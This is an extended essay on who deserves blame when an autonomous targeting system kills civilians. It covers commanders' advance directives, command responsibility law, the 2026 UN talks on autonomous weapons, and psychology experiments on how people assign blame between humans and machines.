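Before the operator or the targeting system decides anything about the covered truck, a commander has chosen the stretch of road, the hours, the target description, and whether the operator must approve strikes or can only stop them. In some of the formal models, a commander who could have withheld the system is responsible for the deaths. Whether that commander also deserves blame depends on what they knew when they made these choices.

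### Tracing responsibility to the decision to deploy

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time for a cyclist, but we still blame the driver for drinking when they knew they would be driving home. Philosophers call this tracing. Someone who lacks control or knowledge at the moment of harm because of their own earlier choice can still be responsible, provided they had enough control and knowledge when they made that choice.

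Porter traces responsibility this way to everyone who delegated the task. Of these people, the commander is usually the last to decide and knows the most about this particular road. Tracing matters most under the advance order, because nobody is deciding anything about the truck when the missile flies. Under approval, the operator remains responsible, and tracing makes the commander responsible too.

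Not knowing that these particular villagers would die does not excuse the commander, just as the drunk driver is not excused by not knowing which cyclist would be on the road. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out that a person operating an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. But on the figures used earlier, a commander who has read the test results and lets the system fire without approval should expect it to destroy about 45 harmless trucks for every 1,000 that pass.

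The reply is stronger when the system makes a new kind of mistake. Suppose an aid agency handed out canvas covers in the village last week, and ordinary trucks under this canvas have the same heat signature as rocket trucks. The system now marks 300 harmless trucks instead of 45. The commander knew that harmless trucks would sometimes match the description, but not that a whole village's trucks would. So whether the commander foresaw the deaths depends on how specifically we describe them.

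One sensible answer is to judge the commander by the risk they could have known about. If a risk of 45 mistakes was too high, the commander is to blame for the order regardless of the canvas. If that risk was acceptable, the commander is to blame only if they should have known about the canvas, for example because a patrol visited the village every day and nobody asked what it had seen.

Unpredictability can also count against the commander. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, would prohibit using such a system if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack. Under that rule, a commander who says that nobody could have known what the weapon would do would come close to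 admitting that its use was prohibited.

A commander can anticipate a weapon's effects without predicting every strike. According to an automatic transcript of the final session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate said that the legal standard is forward-looking, based on a weapon's normal or expected use, and does not require perfect prediction. A commander who studied the tests, kept the limits narrow and had a good reason to attack may therefore owe the families an answer without deserving blame.

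### Advance control directives

An order such as "strike any truck of this shape before dusk" is a weak basis for holding a commander responsible, because it shows little of what the commander considered. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a more detailed order, based on an idea from medicine. In the 1970s, patients began to use advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later became unable to decide. Devitt asks whether a commander could similarly use an "advance control directive" to set out what an autonomous system may do while humans cannot intervene, and bear responsibility for the results.

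She has three situations in mind. Some systems act too fast for people to follow, such as weapons that counter incoming missiles. Others act so slowly that people stop paying attention, such as uncrewed vessels on long undersea patrols. In a swarm, too many machines act at once.

Most of the work happens before commanders sign anything. They would train with the system in exercises, trials and simulations. A simulator can slow down a fast system so they can work through each decision, or speed up a slow one so events come often enough to hold their attention. For a swarm, engineers could run many fast simulations and show commanders how widely the results vary. Devitt notes that a medical directive carries more legal weight if the patient understood the treatments and discussed them with doctors over time. She expects people to judge military directives the same way.

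Her conditions for responsibility are autonomy, knowledge and capability. A commander who was given only the facts that suited someone else's agenda has not freely authorised what follows. Capability includes the ability to reason about hypothetical situations and probabilities, and knowing what will make the system stop.

In the truck case, a careful directive might limit the system to three strikes, forbid any within 500 metres of the village and make it stop if far more trucks match the description than the commander expected. The last condition could have caught the problem with the canvas covers. Investigators would look first at the system's makers if it broke one of these limits, and at the commander if it killed villagers while staying within them. Devitt thinks explicit terms make incidents easier to evaluate afterwards, although a contract may not help to explain behaviour that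 nobody planned. She proposes a method and leaves the specific requirements and prohibitions to others.

Devitt admits that the medical precedent has a weakness. Plenty of evidence shows that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life and no conversation can cover every possibility. She replies that people can restrict an autonomous system to functions they are able to plan for. But war also upsets detailed plans. At the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. A more specific directive shows more clearly what the commander decided, but is also more likely to become outdated. An order that expires after an hour reduces this problem but gives the commander more work.

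Devitt also considers the objection that patients put their own bodies at risk when they sign a directive, while commanders do not. She answers that commanders risk legal responsibility and moral injury. Her answer leaves out the more important difference that a patient's directive has authority because it concerns the patient's own body, whereas the villagers never agreed to anything. A commander's directive can show what the commander decided and how carefully, but not that the commander was entitled to impose the risk on them. It could also become a form that commanders sign without thinking, as could Arkin's pre-mission authorisation.

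### Command responsibility in criminal law

Devitt uses "command responsibility" broadly, to cover a commander's moral and legal responsibility. In international criminal law, it has a narrower meaning, which is a commander's liability for crimes by subordinates that the commander failed to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains the main elements:

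1. Forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime.
2. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities.

The crime must also result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

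A targeting system resembles a subordinate in some ways. Devitt writes that military units, "whether human or machine", must be under the command of a member of the armed forces. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Commanders can often restrict software more tightly than they can restrict frightened soldiers, but they cannot punish it.

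But the first element also requires a crime, and war crimes require a guilty state of mind. If Wood is right that targeting systems are not agents, they cannot commit crimes. The 2025 draft likewise states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". A system that kills villagers by mistake has therefore not committed a crime for which its commander could be liable.

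The doctrine still covers what the operator does. An operator who sees the villagers and approves the strike anyway has probably committed a war crime. A commander who knew about this and left the operator at the console could be liable too. If the operator approves the strike because of a misleading picture, there is normally no crime, and so no command responsibility, however badly the commander arranged the work.

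When a commander personally gives the order in advance, no subordinate decides to attack the truck, so prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own order was a crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who hoped to hit only rocket trucks would be hard to convict. Command responsibility, which is meant to stop leaders from escaping blame for killings by their subordinates, is therefore least useful when a machine makes most of the decisions.

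Legislators could extend the doctrine to machines, and what a commander must have known would then depend on the standard they chose. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a commander "had reason to know", meaning that available information gave warning of the crimes. An unread test report in the commander's office could be enough. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader and would make it easier to convict a commander who never asked for tests. Either standard would be easier to meet after the first week of strikes, when reports of wrecked civilian trucks had started to arrive.

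Commanders must do only what they reasonably can to prevent crimes. In 2018, appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate troops he had sent to another country. A commander also has little power over a missile that is out of radio contact. But while troops can disobey an order to return, the missile cannot be recalled because somebody chose a weapon that works that way. A court applying this rule to machines should therefore consider what the commander could have done before launch, such as shortening the order, reducing the area, requiring approval or not using the weapon.

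Punishing the machine would be pointless. The nearest equivalent to punishment is to investigate the strike, report it and fix or withdraw the system. The 2025 draft asks states to have effective procedures to investigate and report possible violations and act on the results.

A commander can escape criminal liability and still share moral responsibility. The philosopher Seumas Miller understands collective responsibility as joint responsibility, in which each person who contributes to a shared result is individually responsible for it, together with the others. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing about military AI for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, would hold everyone in the chain accountable, but to different degrees. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith is in a different position from one who ignored a known fault, as is an officer who bought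 the system after careful evaluation from one who bought it without. Santoro notes that military law already separates mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and wants to extend these distinctions to the people who design, buy and test weapons. This would help in judging the case of the canvas covers, where the important failure may have been that nobody told the testers what villagers put on their trucks.

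### What the rules say about order

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the main US rule, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. As Santoro notes, it does not specify where or how they should exercise this judgment. Approval, the veto and the order at dawn could therefore all comply.

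The directive is stricter about machines that depart from a human decision. A system must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing. With some exceptions, senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, so several people make decisions about a weapon before the commander does.

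The 11 guiding principles that states agreed under the CCW in 2019 also leave open the order in which humans and machines decide. Humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. But under the principles, humans and machines can interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles do not settle whether the designer, the commander or the operator is responsible.

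States spent the next seven years trying to be more specific. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft would have banned the use of LAWS that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether people could exercise such control before the system selects a target. The December 2025 draft called human judgement and control necessary, but only listed measures that states "should" take to ensure it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the text did not make clear that a lack of control warranted a prohibition.

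Most of the listed measures concern decisions made before an attack. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can carry out on its own. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, which would seem to rule out alteration in the truck case. People should be able to deactivate it in time, but the draft also allows a weapon that deactivates or destroys itself, so even a missile that cannot be recalled might comply.

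At the final session, which ended in September 2026, several delegations resisted any suggestion of continuous control. Singapore opposed a proposal that humans keep the ability to act on their judgment for as long as the system operates, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond. Israel preferred the phrase "control and human judgment" to "human judgment and control", because it thought the older phrase might lead people to think ongoing human control was required. In its view, humans can also exercise judgment when they design a system, plan a mission or activate the weapon. Canada said that control could be direct or indirect, and could come before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that this would let human involvement become merely remote or procedural.

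The chair revised the draft later that week, and the experts adopted a text with the newer phrase on the night of 4 September. According to another automatic transcript from the United Nations, Turkey said before the adoption that, in its understanding, the text does not require constant direct control and a system may act within limits a human has already authorised.

The chair also explained an exception in the definition of LAWS for attacks on a "specific group of targets". The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation, rather than setting a category within which the system picks the targets. An operator who picks out three trucks and sends a missile after them would therefore seem to be using an ordinary weapon, whereas the order at dawn makes the same missile part of an autonomous one. The definition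 depends on who chose the targets, which bears more directly on responsibility than whether a human acted first or last.

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the agreed text as non-binding and reports that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair said the agreed elements require control and human judgment and include measures on accountability, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says late changes removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Commanders need these properties to foresee mistakes and investigators need them to trace mistakes, so the cuts weaken any attempt to base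 responsibility on the decision to deploy.

In November 2026, the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the states that opposed binding commitments. Existing humanitarian law still applies to these weapons.

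### Approving each strike or judging the use as a whole

A rule could require a human to approve every strike, or only require humans to exercise judgment over how an army uses the system. Invented figures for the same 1,000 trucks, 100 of which carry rockets, show why neither rule is always safer.

| Arrangement | Harmless trucks destroyed | Rocket trucks destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 45 | 90 |
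| Approval after 20 minutes of checking | 15 | 81 |
| Approval within 20 seconds | 40 | 85 |
| No approval, but a stricter target description | 10 | 60 |

The operator prevents most of the mistakes when there is time to check but very few in 20 seconds, even though the army has still obeyed a rule requiring approval. A commander who tightens the target description spares more villagers than the operator does even with time to check, but lets many more rocket trucks escape.

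The two rules also mean the families get different explanations. If an operator approved the strike, someone can explain why they thought this truck was carrying rockets. If a commander approved only the use of the system, the explanation may be that the commander accepted a certain rate of mistakes and this strike was one of them. That explanation can be honest and complete, but it is hard to give.

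Santoro thinks armies rely too much on late overrides. In his example, soldiers know little about a threat except that intelligence has linked it to a white van. When they see a white van, they have to judge it by its movements, timing and any departure from local habits. Santoro argues that engineers can in principle build these cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a person. Otherwise, the soldiers are relying on intuition under stress. Critics may object that combat is too varied for a model to learn. Santoro replies that one hurried operator is unlikely to do better in a situation too new for a system trained on extensive data.

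He would therefore have leaders decide in advance how to balance missed threats against civilian harm. Operators would monitor the system's overall behaviour and intervene if its attacks departed from the expected pattern. They would not be the main check on individual strikes. He sees this as a way to meet the directive's requirement for human judgment.

Santoro's argument is convincing for an operator who has almost no time and knows no more than the system does. It is much weaker when the operator can phone a patrol that can see under the canvas. The patrol's report may be systematic evidence that never reaches the system. People can also hold fire because a situation is unfamiliar, which a machine will do only if its designers have provided for it. And an operator who watches for patterns may not notice one until several trucks have been wrecked and the first families killed.

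Those who defend human control at the moment of attack usually want the operator to do more than press a button. Devitt quotes Peter Asaro's requirement that whoever verifies a target and initiates lethal force should be trained, well informed, accountable and have enough time to deliberate. The operator with 20 seconds does not meet this requirement, so a supporter of Asaro can agree with Santoro about that case. But Asaro's requirement gives the commander a reason to slow the strikes down, while Santoro would improve the system and let it work at its own speed.

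Campaigners often call for "meaningful human control". In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with such control. This argument can be circular because, as Devitt observes, people sometimes count humans as being in meaningful control when they are morally and legally responsible for what they decide with an AI. Control can explain responsibility only if we can test for it separately, for example by asking what the person knew, what they could change and how much time they had.

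The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes a position between the two rules. It told the September session that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Somebody therefore has to consider the place and time of each attack, even if the system is already approved for general use.

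How early that person can decide depends on how quickly the facts change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restore a limit that had dropped out of the draft. Under that limit, armies could use LAWS only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon finds it, while a tank will still be military. The limit would rule out the order at dawn, since a truck is a target only because of what it carries, and the commander cannot know at dawn what it will carry at noon.

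## Experiments on how observers assign blame

Jurors or journalists may blame the operator more than the commander for the villagers' deaths, even if the commander deserves more blame. Psychologists study such judgements with vignettes, which are short invented stories written in several versions. Participants typically read one version and rate how much blame each person or machine in it deserves. If two versions differ only in who decides first, a difference between their average ratings suggests that the order affects how observers assign blame.

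### A driver and a backup

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five studies of fatal car crashes, all with participants in the United States. In most of the stories, a man called Hank is in a car on a two-lane mountain road. In the human-first version, Hank drives and the car's software can override him, much like Toyota's Guardian system. In the machine-first version, the software drives and Hank can override it, much like Tesla's Autopilot.

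The crash happens in one of two ways. In a "missed intervention", a man is walking in the car's lane and the brakes fail. The main driver could swerve into the empty lane but stays in the same one. The backup could override this decision and save the man, but does nothing. In a "bad intervention", the man is in the other lane, so the main driver is right not to swerve. The backup overrides this decision and swerves into him. In the truck case's terms, a missed intervention is an unused veto, and a bad intervention is like alteration.

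Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The first study had 786 participants and also included cars with two human drivers or two programs. The second had 779 and added an ordinary car and a fully automated one. In the second study, some participants rated the car and others the company that made it. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the averages, which combine blame and causation.

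| Main driver and backup | Study | Only backup errs: main driver | Only backup errs: backup | Both err: main driver | Both err: backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, machine | 1 | 19 | 84 | 78 | 53 |
| Machine, human | 1 | 16 | 87 | 57 | 73 |
| Human, human | 1 | 21 | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Machine, machine | 1 | 22 | 81 | 68 | 69 |
| Human, machine | 2 | 24 | 78 | 73 | 49 |
| Machine, human | 2 | 22 | 83 | 60 | 70 |

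When only the backup erred, participants put most of the blame on the backup, whether it was the human or the software. When both erred, they blamed the machine less than the human, although the two had made the same mistake. In the first study, a machine working with a human received 11 points less blame as main driver and 15 points less as backup than when both drivers were machines.

The human, however, got about as much blame when paired with a machine as when paired with another human. Hardly any of the blame that the machine and its maker were spared shifted to the human, unlike in a moral crumple zone. Awad and colleagues found that participants rated the human and the machine as about equally competent, so they did not blame the machine less because they thought it a worse driver.

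### Order and type of agent

A missed intervention tests the effect of order better than a bad intervention does, because both drivers do the same thing, one after the other. In a bad intervention, only the second driver errs and swerves, so the ratings cannot show whether participants were responding to the order, the error or the swerve.

Awad and Levine analysed the ratings with regressions, which estimate how much each feature of a story changes a rating while the other features stay the same. The table gives their published results for missed interventions. For studies 2 and 3, it includes only participants who read about cars in which a human and a machine shared control.

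| Study | Data collected | Participants | Effect of being human | Effect of acting second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2017 | 786 | +16.9 | −1.8 |
| 2 | May 2017 | 382 | +17.5 | −6.8 |
| 3 | November 2016 | 389 | +3.6 | +1.7 |
| 4 | January 2019 | 375 | +10.7 | −0.1 |
| 5 | March 2019 | 2,000 | +2.6 | +1.4 |

Participants blamed the human more than the machine in every study. Acting second had no consistent effect on blame. It clearly lowered blame in the second study, mostly because a backup machine received 11 points less blame than a machine that was driving. In the first and third studies, the effects were small, barely statistically significant, and in opposite directions. The last two studies found no reliable effect.

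For bad interventions, making the mistake raised a driver's rating by 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second. The differences between human and machine were at most 3.4 points, and Awad and Levine did not treat them as reliable. So what a driver did mattered most to participants, and who decided first mattered least. Whether the driver was human mattered when both drivers had erred.

When both drivers were human, participants gave each 74 points. This conflicts with the formal models, in which counterfactual responsibility would fall on the backup alone, because the backup could have overridden even a correct decision by the main driver. Participants apparently thought that a driver who does nothing about a man in the road is to blame even if somebody else makes the final decision.

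Order may still have affected blame in ways that don't appear in these averages. The driver who decided first was also in charge of the car. Some participants may have blamed that driver more for being in charge, while others blamed the backup more for having the last chance to act, and these effects could have cancelled out. The backup also had a veto in every shared car, so the studies cannot show whether observers would judge an operator who approved a strike more harshly than one who let a countdown run out.

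Participants are also told that each driver could have prevented the death, and Hank can see the road. No story gives Hank only two seconds to react or a screen that hides the pedestrian, so the experiments cannot show whether the public would excuse him in those situations.

### How much less blame the machine gets

The third study replaced the clear mistakes with a dilemma in which the car would kill either one man or five. Killing five when the car could have killed one counted as the mistake. Ratings were much lower, mostly between 25 and 42, and the human got only slightly more blame than the machine. The 2018 version of the paper reported no reliable difference between them, but the published version reports one after excluding participants who had rated the car's programmer and simplifying the regression. A result that depends on such choices is weak evidence about dilemmas, though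 it doesn't weaken the findings of the first two studies.

For the last two studies, Awad and Levine rewrote the missed intervention as a realistic newspaper article. The fourth study, like the first three, recruited from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The fifth used a sample chosen by the polling company YouGov to represent the US population. Both used the same articles, but the extra blame for the human fell from 10.7 points in the fourth study to 2.6 in the fifth. The drop is therefore more likely due to the participants than to the newspaper style. The YouGov sample had a median age of 49, compared with 32 or 33 in the first three studies.

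The human got more blame than the machine in 33 of the 40 demographic groups in the YouGov sample. But these groups overlap, and a small difference in the whole sample will usually appear in most of them.

Awad and Levine worry that juries will let carmakers off lightly when both drivers err, which would give carmakers too little reason to improve their cars. They point out that before the 1960s, courts and the public mostly blamed drivers for crashes, and carmakers had little liability for injured occupants. Manufacturers designed cars to protect people in a crash only after new laws required it. They therefore suggest national safety rules for shared cars instead of leaving the standard to juries. Such rules may be a good idea anyway, but a difference of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is a weak reason to expect many verdicts to change.

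They also cite the first fatal Tesla Autopilot crash, in 2016, in which neither the car nor the driver braked for a lorry. News reports repeated a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence for this. The case fits their results, but one case cannot show how often the press reacts this way.

The pattern of blame could also affect how people use these systems. If observers blame a machine that wrongly overrides a driver, the driver may learn to leave the machine's mistakes uncorrected. Awad and Levine mention a similar suspicion that some judges deciding whether to release people before trial follow a risk score partly to protect themselves in case a person they release later commits a crime. An operator could have the same motive for leaving a machine's decision in place.

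The data are seven to ten years old, and people may judge machines differently after years of using AI systems. The central result, that the machine gets less blame when both err, appeared in all five published studies, but the same team ran all of them.

### A machine that only gives warnings

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) studied an AI assistant that cannot override the driver. It warns the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the driver decides what to do. The researchers varied whether the assistant was active and whether the car crashed, and 746 participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

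After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. When the driver avoided a crash, they rated an active assistant 137 points more responsible than an inactive one, and about as responsible as the driver. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel made no difference.

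A follow-up with 194 participants used a warning system without AI. The driver's rating was 17 points lower when the system was active, though this difference was not reliable in the regression. The system's rating did not rise. Participants regarded both kinds of system as tools, yet gave a share of the responsibility only to the one with AI. They may have mistakenly assumed that anything called AI can understand a situation.

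A warning ought to leave a driver, like a military operator, with less excuse. Longin and colleagues had considered that a better-informed driver might seem more responsible, but participants held that driver less responsible. The public might therefore be more forgiving of military operators who work with an AI adviser than it should be. The driver acted last in every version, so the results show how much the presence of AI can matter when the order of decisions stays the same.

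### A general and his pilot

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers into an experiment. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. On the way, its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system that can make its own decisions. Kneer and Christen analysed answers from 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany).

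On average, participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI, but they held the human pilot more responsible. The difference was 0.6 standard deviations in the United States, 0.8 in Japan and 1.2 in Germany, where a standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. Participants still attributed moral responsibility to the AI, whose average rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to the middle in Japan.

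In all three countries, participants held the general 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations more responsible when he had sent the AI. The average for general and pilot together hardly changed, so participants seem to have assigned the general much of the responsibility they did not assign the AI. In the car studies, participants did not assign the machine's missing share to the human. The difference may arise because a general chooses whom or what to send, while Hank only shares a car with the software.

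Even so, participants held the general who sent the AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb. Kneer and Christen also cite Feier and colleagues, who found that superiors can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. How much blame commanders can avoid by using a machine may therefore depend on the task and on whether observers are rating responsibility or choosing a punishment.

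This experiment is closer to the advance order than the car studies are, because the general decides first and the pilot later acts without him. But EMEX2 bombs people who are surrendering, whereas the targeting system in the truck case mistakes villagers for a rocket crew. Observers may be more willing to blame a machine for a war crime than for a poor classification, and more willing to excuse a general who could not have expected the crime. The participants came from websites for paid online work, and officers, who know more about what a general can control, might answer differently.

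### Machines and lethal strikes

Other research compares humans and machines in the same role. In the three surveys of *AI in the Sky* (2019), an AI agent, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot must either fire a missile at a terrorist compound, risking a child's life, or cancel the strike. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), Malle and Scheutz review research on such life-and-death decisions. They conclude that many people are willing to judge artificial agents morally and think machines and humans should decide by the same norms.

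People can apply the same norms to humans and machines and still blame them differently. Kneer and Christen describe the wider evidence as mixed. In some experiments, people judged machines less harshly than humans for the same act, while in others they blamed machines as much or more. The car studies suggest one reason for the disagreement. Participants blamed a machine about as much as a human when only one of them had erred, but blamed the machine less when both had. Experiments with a single decision-maker could therefore miss a difference that appears when two share a decision.

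In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) set up two arrangements that resemble approval and the veto. Participants worked with a human or AI expert on drone missions, either to save lives in a search and rescue or to limit deaths in a military operation. The expert either advised the participant, who then decided, or made a decision that the participant could veto.

The main reported differences were between the two types of expert. Participants thought the AI was more capable and accepted its advice and decisions more often, but they trusted the human expert somewhat more on moral matters. They also held the AI less responsible than the human expert and assigned part of the responsibility to its programmers and sellers. This suggests that people can hold a machine's makers responsible when they can rate them separately. But the participants were making the decisions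 themselves, so they may have had reasons to share out responsibility that a juror would not have.

### From judged blame to deserved blame

These experiments give some idea of whom the public would blame after a real strike. If the system misidentified a truck and the operator failed to stop the missile, the public would probably blame the operator at least as much as the system or its maker. If the system sent the missile to the wrong truck after a sound order, the public would probably put most of the blame on the system. Real observers would also hear from lawyers, politicians and grieving families, so these are only rough predictions.

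These experiments matter even if the public is wrong about who is to blame. The philosopher John Danaher argues that when machines cause harm, people will want to punish someone even though nobody may deserve it. He calls this a retribution gap. Kneer and Christen distinguish the danger that people mistakenly blame the wrong person or machine from the danger that someone deliberately steers blame away from those who deserve it. For example, an army that knew how observers react could describe a faulty weapon as an AI that made its own decisions.

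It is harder to say whether common judgements are evidence of who deserves blame. Philosophers already rely on judgements about cases. Frankfurt's argument, for example, depends on readers agreeing that Jones is responsible. If the reactions of a few dozen philosophers count as evidence, it would be odd to ignore those of 2,000 other people. People also use the idea of blame every day, so a theory that implies most of them are wrong about it needs to explain why. Participants also respond to things that ought to matter. They blame the driver who made the mistake, and they hold a general more responsible when no other human chose the attack.

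Michael Moore uses common judgements to defend retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did. *Does suffering suffice?* tested his claim that such views are widespread. When people described the aims of punishment in their own words, they most often mentioned making offenders aware of something, rather than retribution. Anyone who appeals to common judgement therefore needs evidence of what people think, and their answers can depend on how the question is asked.

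Many of the ratings are also hard to accept as judgements of who deserves blame. In the second car study, participants gave the passenger in a fully automated car about 30 points out of 100, though he had no way to control it. People who board a bus also accept a risk, and nobody blames them if it hits someone, so getting into the car seems a weak reason to blame him, though participants may have had it in mind. Longin's participants called a warning system a tool whether or not it was an AI, but they gave it a share of responsibility if it was and almost none if it was not. If machines cannot deserve blame, participants were wrong to give them any, unless they meant the company or were using "blame" as we do when we blame a storm for a power cut.

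In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2020) uses the origins of people's judgements to question Danaher's step from how they do blame to how they should. Debunking arguments try to show that people would have an intuition whether or not it was true. For example, if humans evolved to punish whoever is close to a harm because this kept groups in order, they would feel that even an innocent operator deserved blame. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* links stronger belief in free will with harsher attitudes to punishment. A defender of common judgements could reply that desert depends on freedom, so those who believe people have more freedom should also think they are more deserving of blame or punishment. But then any mistakes people make about free will would also affect their ratings of blame.

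These objections count more against relying on quick ratings than against relying on common judgements in general. Participants in the first four car studies earned 30 to 60 cents, and nobody asked them to defend their answers. Kneer and Christen suggest showing each participant both the human and the AI version, because comparing cases tends to reduce bias. A judgement that people kept after comparing the cases and hearing the arguments would be better evidence, particularly if it did not depend on whether the machine was called an AI.

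By that standard, the lower blame for machines is weak evidence about who deserves blame, since it may come from confusion about what a machine is. The finding that acting second had no consistent effect on blame is somewhat better evidence. It appeared even when both drivers were human, so confusion about machines cannot explain it, and it fits the philosophical view that control and knowledge matter more than order. But both drivers in these stories could have saved the man, so the finding does not show how to judge an operator who had no time to check the target.

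## Experiments on people who decide with a machine

Whether the operator in the truck case deserves blame depends mainly on control and knowledge, which outside observers' ratings cannot measure. Experiments on people who make the decisions themselves come closer to measuring these, because they can show whether seeing a machine's recommendation first changes how well someone uses the available evidence.

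Many of these experiments also ask people how responsible they felt, which is a separate question from how responsible they were. An operator may have a partial excuse if a recommendation makes it harder for them to recognise civilians, but not if it only makes them feel that the system was in charge, because they could still have stopped the strike just as easily.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of following a machine against other evidence. It may arise because people use the machine's recommendation as a shortcut and stop looking for other information. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of drug prescribing in which errors rose by 57% when the software wrongly warned that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

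They also describe RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The first figure covers all ratings and the second only the high ones, so officials should usually agree if most prisoners get a low rating and most of those ratings are right. But the officials probably don't know how often the high ratings are wrong, since nobody shows them that figure when they use the system.

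The kind of help a machine gives also affects how well people decide. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2007 study in which people made correct decisions less often with highly reliable systems that recommended what to do than with systems that only supplied information. A screen that reads "rocket carrier" may therefore be riskier than one that shows the truck's heat signature and leaves the operator to identify it.

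### Judging before or after the advice

One possible remedy is to have people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two online experiments. Participants read witness testimony about a defendant and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. They also saw a rating, either high or low, from what they believed was an AI system, and could confirm or change it. In fact, the experimenters chose the ratings themselves and made a third of them contradict the testimony.

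In the first experiment, 150 Spanish participants each judged three defendants, and the AI's rating was wrong for the last one. One group of 76 saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other 74 gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or changed the rating. Everyone judged the probability of guilt to be high, medium or low. In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine defendants, and the AI's rating was wrong for three of them. Participants gave their own judgements on a scale from 0 to 100.

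| Cases with a wrong AI rating | Saw AI rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: own judgement right | 37% | 66% |
| Experiment 1: right when confirming or changing the rating | 34% | 43% |
| Experiment 2: average guilt score when testimony suggested innocence | 28 | 18 |
| Experiment 2: average guilt score when testimony suggested guilt | 71 | 80 |
| Experiment 2: right in all three cases when confirming or changing the rating | 30% | 31% |

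People who judged before seeing the wrong rating made better judgements than those who saw it first, but most of this advantage disappeared once they had seen it too. In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right before they saw the rating, and 32 were right afterwards. The remaining gap between the two groups was too small to be reliable. In the second experiment, the two groups' final answers were about equally accurate. People used different scales for their own judgements and their final answers, so it is unclear how much the rating changed their minds.

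In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's mistake, while 67 settled on a medium probability of guilt. The wrong rating seems to have left many people unsure rather than persuaded. A missile operator has no medium option, and if the operator can only veto a strike, hesitating allows it to go ahead.

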